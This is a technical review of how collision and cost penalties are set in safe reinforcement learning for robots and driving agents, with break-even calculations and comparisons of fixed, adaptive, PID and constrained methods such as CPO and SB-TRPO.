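### A check on the exchange rate

Designers can find out what a reward implies before they train anything. Knox and colleagues propose comparing three trips: one that arrives safely, one that goes well until a crash halfway, and one in which the vehicle stays parked. Let G be the total reward for a trip. The check finds the probability p of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

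G(parked) = p G(safe) + (1 − p) G(crash)

The reward favours driving if the chance of arriving safely is above p, and staying parked if it is below p. The designer can then ask whether people would accept a crash rate of 1 − p.

For example, one of the rewards that Knox and colleagues checked was for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. A crash looks ten times as bad as a success is good. With their assumptions about trip length, the totals are 0.8 for a safe crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. This gives

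p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.83

so driving scores higher as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in six. Because each trip is only about 20 metres long, that is one crash every 110 metres.

Knox and colleagues could apply the check to nine of their ten driving papers. Here are three of the results:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely | Distance per crash at break-even |
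|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Driving in a simulated town | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None |

The crash total for the crowd task comes from the reward formula, evaluated at the average driving speed. The paper's appendix gives −515.71, which omits the part that depends on speed, but its break-even distance matches the full formula.

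In the town task, even a trip that is certain to end in a crash scores higher than staying parked. The car earns 1 for every metre of progress, while total damage to the car subtracts only 0.00002. Seven of the nine rewards had this fault, although one of the seven was for a racing game. Under the strictest reward, which was for driving through a crowd, driving would still score higher than staying parked at a crash rate about 2,000 times the paper's rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

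Under all nine rewards, a safe arrival earns more than a crash, so an agent that can avoid crashing still has a reason to. The fault matters when the agent cannot drive safely and should refuse. The calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, and relies on assumed speeds and trip lengths.

Knox and colleagues argue that designers don't need to weaken the collision penalty to keep a beginner from learning never to move. The designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. A penalty chosen this way suits the algorithm, time step and ending rule used in those trials. Only one of the ten papers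 fully reported its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step, so readers of the other nine could not have worked out how heavy the penalty was.

### The check applied to robot navigation

*Double Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Low Dimensional Sensing Mapless Navigation* (2023) uses a reward simple enough to check by hand. The robot earns 200 for reaching its goal, loses 20 for a collision and gets 0 if it does neither within 500 steps. The break-even probability is

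p = 20 / (200 + 20) ≈ 0.09

Trying to reach the goal therefore scores higher than staying still as long as the robot crashes fewer than ten times for every arrival.

The reward in *RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark for indoor robots with cameras, fails the check. The robot earns 1 for each metre of progress and 1 on arrival, and loses 0.01 per step and 0.1 for a collision. For a goal 6 metres away that takes about 30 steps to reach, a safe trip earns about 6.7 and a crash halfway earns about 2.75, while staying still loses 0.01 per step.

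An agent trained on this reward still has a strong reason to avoid collisions. An episode has up to 32 goals in a row, and a crash ends it. A robot that earns 6.7 every 30 steps makes about 0.22 per step, so with γ = 0.99 a crash forfeits about 22 in future reward. This loss is more than 200 times as large as the stated penalty. With the same reward in a simulator where episodes continue after a collision, lost time would be almost the only thing discouraging the robot from crashing.

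In Safety Gym's Goal task, a robot standing still outside the hazards has a return and a cost of 0. Driving scores higher only if its expected return J_R minus the penalty λJ_C is above 0, so its expected cost J_C must be below J_R / λ. For a robot with a return of 25, the break-even cost is 250 unsafe steps per episode at λ = 0.1, 25 at λ = 1 and 2.5 at λ = 10. The break-even cost is much lower for a robot that is still learning. If its return is 2 and λ = 1, standing still scores higher once driving averages more than two unsafe steps per episode.

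## What happens when the penalty is made very large?

Under the largest penalties in the earlier sweeps, Pham and colleagues' robot arm stayed near its starting position, and Achiam and colleagues' running robot earned no reward. A robot may stop doing its task because stopping is the best response to the penalty, in which case the designer has to lower the penalty or accept the result. It may also stop because training failed to find a better behavior, and then a different way of training may help.

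### When a finite penalty is enough

Suppose a robot can always stay safe if it chooses well, but one wrong action, such as driving too fast towards a wall, leads to an unavoidable failure H steps later. After the failure, it loses P at every step. At all other steps, its reward is between r_min and r_max.

At best, the wrong action earns r_max for H steps before the losses begin. With a discount factor γ, the total is

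[r_max (1 − γ^H) − Pγ^H] / (1 − γ)

Even the least rewarding safe policy earns r_min at every step, for a total of r_min / (1 − γ). Staying safe is therefore better whenever

P > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

If failure comes sooner than H steps, a smaller penalty is enough. For rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives these values:

| Steps before failure (H) | Sufficient penalty per step, γ = 0.99 | Sufficient penalty per step, γ = 0.9 |
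|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 37,600 |

If failure ends the episode and the robot incurs the penalty only once, the figures for γ = 0.99 become 10.6 and 173. The penalty has to be larger when failure comes later, because discounting gives later penalties less weight.

Above the threshold, increasing the penalty further does not change which policy is best. Only policies with zero cost can be best there, and the penalty does not reduce their scores, so the best is the one with the highest return. In the earlier example with fast, careful and still policies, the still policy is best above λ = 0.75. If the robot also had a slow policy with a return of 8 and no cost, it would score higher than the still policy under every penalty. Staying still is optimal under a very large penalty only if the robot cannot do anything useful at zero cost.

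The calculation fails if every useful route carries some risk, as in the clearance model, where the chance of contact never reaches zero.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a finite bound for a different kind of penalty. Zhang and colleagues limit the expected discounted future cost from each state to 0.1, and the penalty is κ times any excess over that limit. This gives the same solution as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier needed in any state. They used κ = 5 in all their tasks. On a running robot with a speed limit, the learning curves were almost identical for all sufficiently large values of κ.

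One likely reason is that this penalty disappears once the predicted cost is within the limit, whereas an ordinary penalty λc still applies to every unsafe step. The bound also has an exception in states where an accident has become unavoidable. The multiplier there may be infinite, so no finite κ is large enough.

### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy as safe as possible, whatever the task reward. In their setting, an episode ends when the robot reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and rewards are not discounted. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, so a policy can count as safe even when the robot cannot avoid all risk.

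The penalty depends on two properties of the environment:

- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish.
- The controllability K measures how much the robot's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, take the starting state where their chances of a safe ending differ most. K is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

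Pairs of equally safe policies have to be left out, or K would be zero in any maze with two safe routes. The Minmax penalty is then the reward

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) D / K}

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. The reasoning behind D / K is that a riskier policy can gain at most about (R_max − R_min)D in ordinary reward along the way. A safer policy reduces the chance of failure by at least K in some state. The penalty multiplied by K therefore has to outweigh the largest possible gain.

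In one example, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. Each ordinary step loses 1, so reaching the goal gives −2. The robot prefers the goal only if the unsafe state gives less than −2, and −2 is the Minmax penalty. When the moves become random, controllability (K) falls to 1 − 2p, where p, which is at most one half, sets the amount of randomness. At p = 0.4, K is 0.2, which alone makes the penalty five times as large.

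A penalty smaller than the Minmax value can still make the optimal policy safe, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that any smaller penalty makes it unsafe. Suppose that a robot at a fork has its goal one step away on one side and a one-way, ten-step road to a hazard on the other. If each step has a reward of -1, the robot will choose the goal even without a penalty. In their own example, some penalties smaller than the Minmax value gave safe policies. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is large enough for any task reward, but often larger than a particular task needs.

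Calculating D and K would require knowing every policy, so the practical algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's predictions. It records the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted for any state, and the highest and lowest rewards. Whenever the robot enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest. It treats K as 1 and relies on repeated accidents to correct for randomness, since each accident lowers the predicted values and so increases the next penalty.

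A simplified calculation shows where this feedback leads. Suppose that the best state is worth 1, and that from the worst state the robot fails with probability q and otherwise earns nothing. The worst state is then worth −qP, so the penalty settles where P = 1 + qP, or

P = 1 / (1 − q)

That is 1.3 when q is 0.25 and 10 when q is 0.9. If failure is certain from some state, the penalty never settles.

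### Tests of the Minmax penalty

The first test was a small grid with lava, a wall and a goal. The robot earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and random moves replaced a quarter of its own. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained it with penalties from 0 to 5 for entering the lava and averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, while with large ones the robot took longer to settle on a policy. With the estimated penalty, the robot had a low failure rate and learned faster than it did with the penalties that slowed it most.

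They also varied the share of random moves. With no random moves, a fairly small penalty consistently kept the robot out of the lava. When half the moves were random, the algorithm arrived at a larger penalty, but the failure rate still rose because the robot started next to the lava.

For Safety Gym, they changed PointGoal1 so that touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They added the Minmax estimate to TRPO, an algorithm related to PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. Over ten runs, this version failed far less often than plain TRPO, a Lagrangian version of TRPO, or CPO, a constrained algorithm from Achiam and colleagues, but it also earned a lower return. The other three methods learned to collect reward quickly on short trips that often ended in a collision, even with a cost limit of 0.

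In the original PointGoal1, where the episode continues after contact, the Minmax agent was again safer than the others but struggled to earn reward. The theory does not cover this case, because the robot can incur the penalty at every step inside a hazard instead of once. Nangue Tasse and colleagues did not try a range of fixed penalties in Safety Gym, so the experiment does not show whether their estimate is better than a well-chosen constant.

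### The stopping trap

Even when the penalty is small enough for a useful policy to be optimal, an agent may stop moving before it learns that policy. At λ = 0.6 in the three-policy example, the fast policy scores −5, the careful policy scores 3 and the still policy scores 0. The careful policy is best, but an agent that has learned only the fast one can immediately raise its score by stopping. It then meets no hazards, so it learns nothing more about avoiding them.

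A simple model shows when this happens. Let u be how much the robot drives, from 0 to 1, and let k be its skill at avoiding hazards, also from 0 to 1. Suppose its return is u(25 − 10k) and its cost is u(50 − 30k). Then full driving with no skill is the fast policy, and full driving with full skill is careful. At λ = 0.6, the penalised total is

u(8k − 5)

Driving more raises the total only if the robot's skill, k, is above 0.625. Below that, each update reduces u, the amount the robot drives. Gaining skill always raises the total while the robot drives, but by an amount proportional to u, so the incentive to learn weakens as the robot drives less. The result depends on whether k passes 0.625 before the robot stops driving.

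| λ | Fast | Careful | Skill needed before driving pays | Minimum speed of learning skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 7 | None | Any |
| 0.55 | −2.5 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | −5 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | −10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

*Invented figures. The last column compares the step size for skill with the step size for driving, under exact gradient ascent from the fast policy.*

At λ = 0.7 the agent must learn to avoid hazards almost as fast as it learns to slow down. This is hard because slowing down takes one simple change, while avoiding hazards requires responding correctly to many sensor readings. Careful is the best policy in every row of the table, so an agent caught in the trap has failed to learn the best policy.

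Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) prove in *SB-TRPO* that something similar can happen to CPO when the cost limit is 0. In their two-state example, the robot can move from the first state to the second, where one action earns reward safely and another risks a cost. The best policy moves on and then takes the safe action. But as long as the robot sometimes takes the risky action, moving on raises the expected cost. CPO reduces cost as fast as it can until the policy meets the limit, so it never increases the probability of moving on. If that probability starts at one half, the final return is at most half the best policy's return.

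### Fewer useful trials and noisier estimates

A large penalty also makes it harder to estimate how good an action is. Suppose that a route has a 1 per cent chance of a collision with penalty P. After n attempts, the typical chance error in the average penalty is

P √(0.01 × 0.99 / n)

With 100 attempts, the error is 0.01 for a penalty of 1 and about 1 for a penalty of 100. The required number of attempts grows with the square of the penalty, so a penalty 100 times as large needs 10,000 times as many attempts for the same accuracy.

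This matters little when one route is much riskier than another, because the difference between their expected penalties grows too. It matters more when the agent compares two equally risky routes of different lengths. In the earlier detour example, ten extra steps reduced the return by 0.25. With a penalty of 100, the agent would need about 1,600 attempts at a route to bring the error in its estimate down to 0.25.

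Many versions of PPO standardise the advantages, which creates a related problem. If one step in 100 has an advantage of about −100 and the rest are close to zero, the standard deviation is about 10. An ordinary step of progress worth 0.025 then counts as only 0.0025 in the update, so the agent learns little about its task from that batch.

A neural network can also spread the effect of a penalty to situations that resemble the accident. An agent that has just hit a hazard may become less likely to drive near any hazard, including those it could pass safely, and then has fewer chances to learn that it can pass them. The slower learning in the lava grid is consistent with these effects but does not distinguish between them.

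### Experiments that allow no unsafe steps

With an adaptive penalty and a cost limit of 0, the penalty can become very large without the designer choosing it. The penalty multiplier falls only when cost is below the limit. Cost can never be below 0, so the multiplier can rise but never fall, as Wagner and colleagues point out. Any penalty that builds up while the agent is still clumsy therefore remains after the agent improves.

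Zhang and colleagues set a cost limit of 0 on a task where a cart had to balance a pole while keeping the pole's angle and rotation speed small. CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO failed to improve their policies and still had costs above zero. Zhang and colleagues' method, which limits predicted future cost in every state and then corrects unsafe actions, reached zero cost. They argue that a limit on the whole episode gives the agent too little information about which of its actions caused a violation. They also tested fixed penalties of different sizes on the same task to support their claim that a penalty may fail to make the agent cautious if it is too small and may discourage exploration if it is too large.

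In a Safety Gym navigation task, the last unsafe steps were difficult to remove. An agent trained without regard to safety had a return of 13.65 and spent 5.4 per cent of its steps in hazards. A Lagrangian method with one multiplier reduced the return to 12.28 and the share of steps in hazards to 2.5 per cent. A method with a separate multiplier for each state lowered that share to 1.8 per cent, but its return was only 9.66. The difference in safety between the two methods is within the uncertainty of the results.

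Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, used a limit of 0 in Safety Gym's Push task. They trained each method four times and tested each final policy for 50 episodes. Each cell in the table gives the success rate followed by the average cost.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Yang and colleagues' planner |
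|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 | 0%, 8.3 | 8%, 1.4 | 77%, 5.0 | 84%, 0 |
| CarPush1 | 2%, 2.3 | 11%, 3.6 | 83%, 14.4 | 88%, 0 |
| PointPush2 | 3%, 4.8 | 2%, 4.7 | 40%, 27.4 | 57%, 0 |
| CarPush2 | 1%, 54.0 | 0%, 7.3 | 38%, 41.6 | 58%, 0.25 |

The Lagrangian agents almost never completed the task, and most of them still touched hazards. Yang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training under the stricter limit. They compared their results with earlier work that used a limit of 25, not with their own runs at that limit, so other differences may have contributed. However, Spoor and colleagues' fixed-penalty results for PointPush1 also suggest that a stricter limit reduces task performance, with a much lower return at a limit of 10 than at 25.

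Yang and colleagues' method keeps the agent from learning to stand still by leaving safety to a separate planner. The learning agent chooses a nearby position for the robot to reach, and the planner looks for a path there that keeps a set distance from every obstacle. The agent trains on task reward alone, so it has no penalty to avoid by stopping. When Yang and colleagues replaced the planner with a second policy trained by PPO-Lagrangian, performance became poor again.

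The planner requires information on roughly where the obstacles are and which objects the robot may touch, and it assumes that obstacles do not move. It also takes 0.083 seconds per decision on average, almost 500 times as long as the other methods. In ten trials with a real arm pushing a box, it succeeded eight times and TRPO-Lagrangian never did, and neither method made any unsafe contact.

### SB-TRPO

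Wagner and colleagues propose SB-TRPO, a method for pursuing zero cost without giving up task reward at every update. It estimates the largest cost reduction possible within a small change to the policy, then requires only a fraction β of that reduction, usually 0.75, and uses the remaining freedom to increase return.

For example, suppose the safest small update would remove 4 unsafe steps, while the most rewarding one would add 1. With β = 0.75, the new update has to remove 3. Weighting the safest update by 0.8 and the most rewarding one by 0.2 does this, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3. With β = 1, the idealised method becomes CPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that for β below 1 it reaches the lowest possible cost and the best return available at that cost, if the number of states is finite and the calculations are exact.

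They compared SB-TRPO with ten existing algorithms at a limit of 0, using the hardest level of several Safety-Gymnasium tasks and five runs of 20 million steps. These are some of the results for PointGoal2:

| Method | Return | Cost | Episodes without an unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO, a variant of CPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
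| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| FOCOPS, another constrained method | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

CPO and C-TRPO did worse on both return and cost than a robot standing still outside the hazards, which would score zero on each. Training therefore failed to find even the simplest safe behaviour, so these policies are not cautious choices on the frontier. In videos of a similar task, Wagner and colleagues saw robots trained with both methods avoid the area containing the goals and hazards. Moving away from a goal reduces the progress reward, which would explain the negative returns.

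SB-TRPO earned a higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian at about the same average cost, but neither reached zero cost. SB-TRPO averaged 18 unsafe steps per episode, and because only about a third of episodes had any, those episodes averaged about 56 each. In a circling task with the Car robot, 99 per cent of SB-TRPO's episodes were free of unsafe steps, though TRPO-Lagrangian earned a higher return there.

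Wagner and colleagues also reran four of the older methods with a limit of 15. They measured safe return, which counts any episode with an unsafe step as zero. In PointGoal2, C-TRPO's safe return rose from −2.2 to 1.2, while its share of safe episodes fell from 88 to 66 per cent. These figures are close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68 per cent, so a looser limit removed most of SB-TRPO's advantage in this task. But in a swimming task with a speed limit, the same change reduced C-TRPO's share of safe episodes from 97 to 1 per cent. A suitable nonzero limit would therefore have to vary by task, whereas SB-TRPO used the same β throughout.

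SB-TRPO removes the need to choose a penalty coefficient, but the designer still has to set β, and the results can be sensitive to it. The main version of SB-TRPO evaluates actions from complete episodes. In another version, which uses a learned value estimate, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 cut the safe return in PointGoal2 from 5.0 to 1.7 and increased the share of safe episodes from 51 to 69 per cent.

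### Adding the penalty after the task is learned

An agent could also learn the task before it receives any penalty. Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025), in *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with simulated robots that use a camera to find objects in rooms. For the first million episodes, collisions did not affect the reward, but a separate network learned to predict whether moving forward would cause one. For the next two million, each collision reduced the reward by 0.5, and the policy received predictions from that network, whose parameters were now fixed.

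The main measure was the share of episodes in which the robot reached its target without a collision. The simulated results below come from one navigation model, averaged over five runs, and the real-world results come from a different model.

| Training | Penalty in the simulated test | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision penalty | 0 | 60.0% | 0 of 15 |
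| Penalty from the start | 0.1 | 61.2% | 1 of 15 |
| Penalty in the second stage | 0.5 | 63.3% | 4 of 15 |
| Second-stage penalty and predictor | 0.5 | 65.3% | 12 of 15 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two-stage schedule contributed most to the improvement in simulation. But the delayed penalty was also five times as large as the one used from the start, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain from 61.2 to 63.3 per cent came from the delay. On the real robot, the difference between one and four successes could easily be due to chance. The predictor made a clearer difference there, although in those trials the robot detected obstacles with a laser scanner instead of its camera.

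The three-policy example suggests why delaying the penalty can help and why it may not be enough. An untrained robot with a return of 2 and a cost of 50 does better by stopping when λ is above 0.04. Once it has learned the fast policy, which has a return of 25 at the same cost, stopping is better only when λ is above 0.5. Learning the task first therefore lets the agent tolerate a much larger penalty. But if the designer then introduces λ = 0.7 all at once, the fast policy scores −10, and the agent still does better by stopping than by continuing with it.

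Raising the penalty gradually could avoid this. At λ = 0.4, driving scores higher than stopping at any level of skill, and careful driving already scores higher than fast driving, so the agent can learn to avoid hazards without first finding it better to stop. Once it has learned to drive carefully, the designer can raise λ to 0.7, where careful driving still scores 1. Knox and colleagues recommend this schedule for driving.

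Wagner and colleagues' comparison includes one method of this kind, P3O, whose multiplier rises steadily to a fixed maximum. It was the only one of the ten older algorithms with a positive safe return in both Push tasks. But in PointGoal2, its safe return was about zero and its average cost was 36. P3O also differs from the other algorithms in how it updates the policy, so its results in Push may not be due to the gradual increase in the multiplier.

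## Is it better to fix the penalty or to let a cost limit set it?

A designer who uses a fixed penalty and has a cost limit to meet must train agents with different penalty coefficients until one agent's cost is close to the limit. The Lagrangian method needs only one training run because it adjusts the coefficient during training, but the agent then has to learn while its penalty keeps changing.

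### How the update works

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures the average cost and applies

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used η = 0.035. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 50, one update raises λ by 0.035 × 25 = 0.875. If the cost stayed at 50, four updates would raise λ by 3.5. λ stops changing when the cost equals the limit, or when λ is 0 and the cost is below the limit.

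λ can rise faster than it can fall. At a cost of 100, one update raises it by 2.6, but the most an update can lower it, at a cost of 0, is 0.875. With a limit of 10, the largest possible decrease is only 0.35, so a penalty that has risen too far takes longer to come down under a stricter limit.

In these experiments, λ started at 0.001 and was updated after every 20,000 steps (20 episodes), so the agent began training with almost no penalty.

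### Why cost and penalty oscillate

The update adds up excess cost over time. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling, so λ peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. By then the penalty is stronger than necessary, so the cost continues to fall and the agent gives up return for more safety than the designer asked for. λ then falls until the cost rises past the limit again.

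A simple model shows the cycle. Suppose that the cost stays constant when λ has the right value, λ*, and that each unit of λ above λ* lowers the cost by b steps at every update. Let x be the excess cost, J_C − d. If time is continuous, x changes at the rate −b(λ − λ*) and λ changes at the rate ηx. Together these give

x″ = −bηx

where x″ is the second derivative of x. A weight on a spring without friction obeys the same equation. It swings for ever, with a period of 2π/√(bη). With b = 1 and η = 0.035, one cycle takes about 34 updates. If the cost swings 10 steps either side of a limit of 25, λ swings 1.9 either side of λ*.

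| Cost | λ compared with λ* | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Equal | λ rises |
| 25 | 1.9 too high | Cost falls below the limit |
| 15 | Equal | λ falls |
| 25 | 1.9 too low | Cost rises above the limit |

Stooke and colleagues found this pattern in training. In one run with the four-legged Doggo robot, cost and λ oscillated throughout, a quarter of a cycle apart. In most Safety Gym environments, they saw either oscillations or an overshoot that was slow to settle. In a real task, the curvature of return and cost can damp the swings, so they may also die out on their own.

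A larger step size η shortens the cycle and reduces the swings in cost. Stooke and colleagues tested a wide range of step sizes on DoggoGoal2 and found that the oscillations disappeared when η was large enough, but the return fell as well. With a large η, λ follows the noise in the measured cost. If chance moves the average cost by 10 steps, λ changes by 0.01 when η is 0.001 and by 1 when η is 0.1. In a run at the higher value, the weight on cost jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, so the agent had little time to learn the task under a steady weight.

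### Proportional and derivative terms

Control engineers call a rule that responds to accumulated error "integral control". Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of the standard PID controller, whose letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Their rule is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

where K_P, K_I and K_D are constants that the designer chooses, called gains, and

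- Δ is the current excess cost, J_C − d;
- I is the running total of Δ, with a minimum of 0;
- ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or 0 if the cost has fallen.

When K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is essentially the ordinary update with K_I in place of η. The next table shows four updates under each rule with a limit of 25.

| Cost | λ, integral only | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
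| 50 | 0.88 | 3.38 |
| 40 | 1.40 | 2.90 |
| 25 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

*Invented costs, with K_I = 0.035 and K_P = 0.1.*

With the proportional term, the penalty is strongest when the cost is highest, and it eases off while the cost is still coming down. In the spring model the new term acts as friction:

x″ + bK_P x′ + bηx = 0

With K_P = 0.1, each swing is less than a fifth as large as the same swing one cycle earlier.

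The proportional term alone cannot keep the cost at the limit. With K_P = 0.1, it would hold λ at 2 only if the cost stayed 20 steps above the limit. The integral term removes this excess.

The derivative term can act before the agent reaches the limit. If the cost rises from 15 to 20, a derivative gain of 0.2 adds 1 to λ even though the agent is still under the limit. The term is zero when the cost falls, so it slows increases without hindering decreases. In Stooke and colleagues' tests on DoggoButton1, it removed the initial overshoot with or without a proportional term.

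Stooke and colleagues tested proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 on four environments, from PointGoal1 to DoggoGoal2, with four runs per setting. Both gains reduced the total excess cost during training for every integral gain below 0.1. Above 0.1, the fast integral term dominated. On DoggoGoal2, the proportional term also gave combinations of high return and low excess cost that the ordinary update did not reach at any step size. They chose the gains by hand and smoothed the noisy cost estimates before applying the proportional and derivative terms. Without the smoothing, the same formula may produce a much more erratic penalty.

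### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues took a different route with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that meet two conditions: the estimated cost is within the limit, and the action probabilities stay close to those of the current policy. The second condition defines a "trust region", within which estimates based on the current policy's experience are reasonably accurate. Solving this small problem produces a penalty coefficient, which CPO calculates afresh each time. Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's discounted cost is at most

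d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε measures how much the new policy can change the expected cost from any one state. The guarantee is loose for ordinary settings. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400ε. Since a cost of 0 or 1 per step cannot add up to more than 100 after discounting, the bound says nothing useful unless ε is below about 0.07. The practical algorithm also approximates the calculation, so it can exceed the limit by more than the theorem allows.

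### The Safety Gym baselines

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO on the 18 Safety Gym environments that contain hazards. They ran each algorithm three times per environment, with a cost limit of 25. To average over tasks with different scales, they divided each score by that of a baseline, PPO trained without cost information. For violations, they divided the agent's excess over the cost limit by the baseline's excess. If the baseline had a cost of 75 and another agent 30, that agent's violation would be 5 / 50, or 10 per cent.

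| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 27% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 25% |

The Lagrangian agents came close to the cost limit and lost most of their return. Part of this loss may have been unavoidable, because the unconstrained agents earned their return by driving through hazards, and nobody knows how much return an agent can earn within a cost of 25.

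Results also varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35 per cent of the return with the Point robot, 37 per cent with Car and none with Doggo. Unconstrained PPO did learn to walk with Doggo, so the task was learnable, and Ray and colleagues conclude that their constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking. CPO's violation was about 36 per cent with Point and Car but 107 per cent with Doggo, which is worse than that of an agent that ignored cost.

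In Safety Gym, CPO exceeded the cost limit in almost every environment, while the simpler Lagrangian methods mostly kept to it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts CPO's original paper, in which Achiam and colleagues said that the algorithm nearly satisfies its constraints at every update and reported that it enforced them on simulated robots. Joshua Achiam is an author of both papers, so bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the predictor of future accidents that Achiam and colleagues had added to the cost. Ray and colleagues tuned every algorithm by hand and warned that none of the scores represents the best an algorithm could do.

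CPO does not always incur high costs. In Wagner and colleagues' later tests with a cost limit of 0, it had a fairly low cost and a negative return on PointGoal2. Its ranking therefore depends on the limit, the implementation and the task.

### Fixed and adaptive penalties on the same tasks

None of the Safety Gym baselines used a fixed nonzero penalty, so they cannot show whether an adaptive one is better. Spoor and colleagues compared the two in two versions of the same study. In the first version, they trained agents with the Point robot on Safety-Gymnasium's Circle, Goal, Button and Push tasks, using a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. They tested 25 fixed coefficients per task, found the coefficient at which the cost crossed the limit, and compared it with the ordinary Lagrangian update, which they call gradient ascent.

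The fixed and adaptive penalties finished with about the same return and cost in Circle and Goal, but the adaptive penalty did better in Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues concluded that updating the penalty automatically can work as well as the best fixed penalty, and sometimes better.

They attribute the advantage to how the agents' behavior changed during training. The adaptive agents first learned to collect reward and then reduced their cost, whereas the fixed-penalty agents were cautious from the start. An adaptive penalty that starts near zero therefore works much like a delayed penalty, which can help an agent avoid the stopping trap. The adaptive agents also took more risks early on than the fixed-penalty agents, which weakens one of Ray and colleagues' objections to fixed penalties, that they do not ensure safety during training.

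Some of the advantage may not be real. The Push agents were still learning when training ended, so a method that learns more slowly would look worse than it is. Return was also almost linear in cost in all four tasks, and in that case a small error in the fixed coefficient can cause a large error in cost.

The revised version, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, does not show that adaptive penalties are better in general. The frontiers described earlier come from this version, which used longer training, balanced gradients, and eight tasks with two cost limits each. Spoor and colleagues compared a fixed penalty, the gradient update and a PID update at each limit, and no method was best in every case. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the PID agents finished with a cost of 27.5, while the fixed penalty coefficient chosen from the sweep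 gave 8.5.

### Was the PID penalty too slow?

The PID result probably reflects the chosen gains more than the method. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and the derivative term switched off. At a cost of 50 and a limit of 25, the integral term adds 0.0025 to λ per update, while the gradient update adds 0.875, which is 350 times as much.

The fixed coefficient that met the limit of 10 on PointGoal1 was 4.67. If the PID runs also updated λ every 20,000 steps, there were 1,750 updates in 35 million steps. For λ to reach 4.67 by the end, the cost would have had to average about 27 steps above the limit throughout training. Training may have been too short for λ to rise far enough.

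The proportional term was just as weak. Stooke and colleagues used gains at least 1,000 times as large, or 100 times if their listed cost scaling of 1/10 applies here. This was therefore close to a test of slow integral control with hardly any damping.

The first version of the study used the same gains and measured how often agents broke the limit of 25 after first reaching it. It averaged six runs per method. The returns below are the highest the agents reached while within the limit.

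| Task | Best return, gradient update | Share of time over the limit | Best return, PID update | Share of time over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 47.0 | 44.7% | 47.8 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.8 | 47.3% | Limit not reached | Limit not reached |
| Button | 5.2 | 24.4% | 4.2 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.0 | 20.8% | 3.6 | 2.2% |

λ was much steadier with the PID setting, but the agents did not always break the limit less often. In Goal they never got down to it. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control needs careful tuning and does not work reliably with settings taken from elsewhere. The experiment supports this conclusion, but it cannot show how well-chosen gains would have performed.

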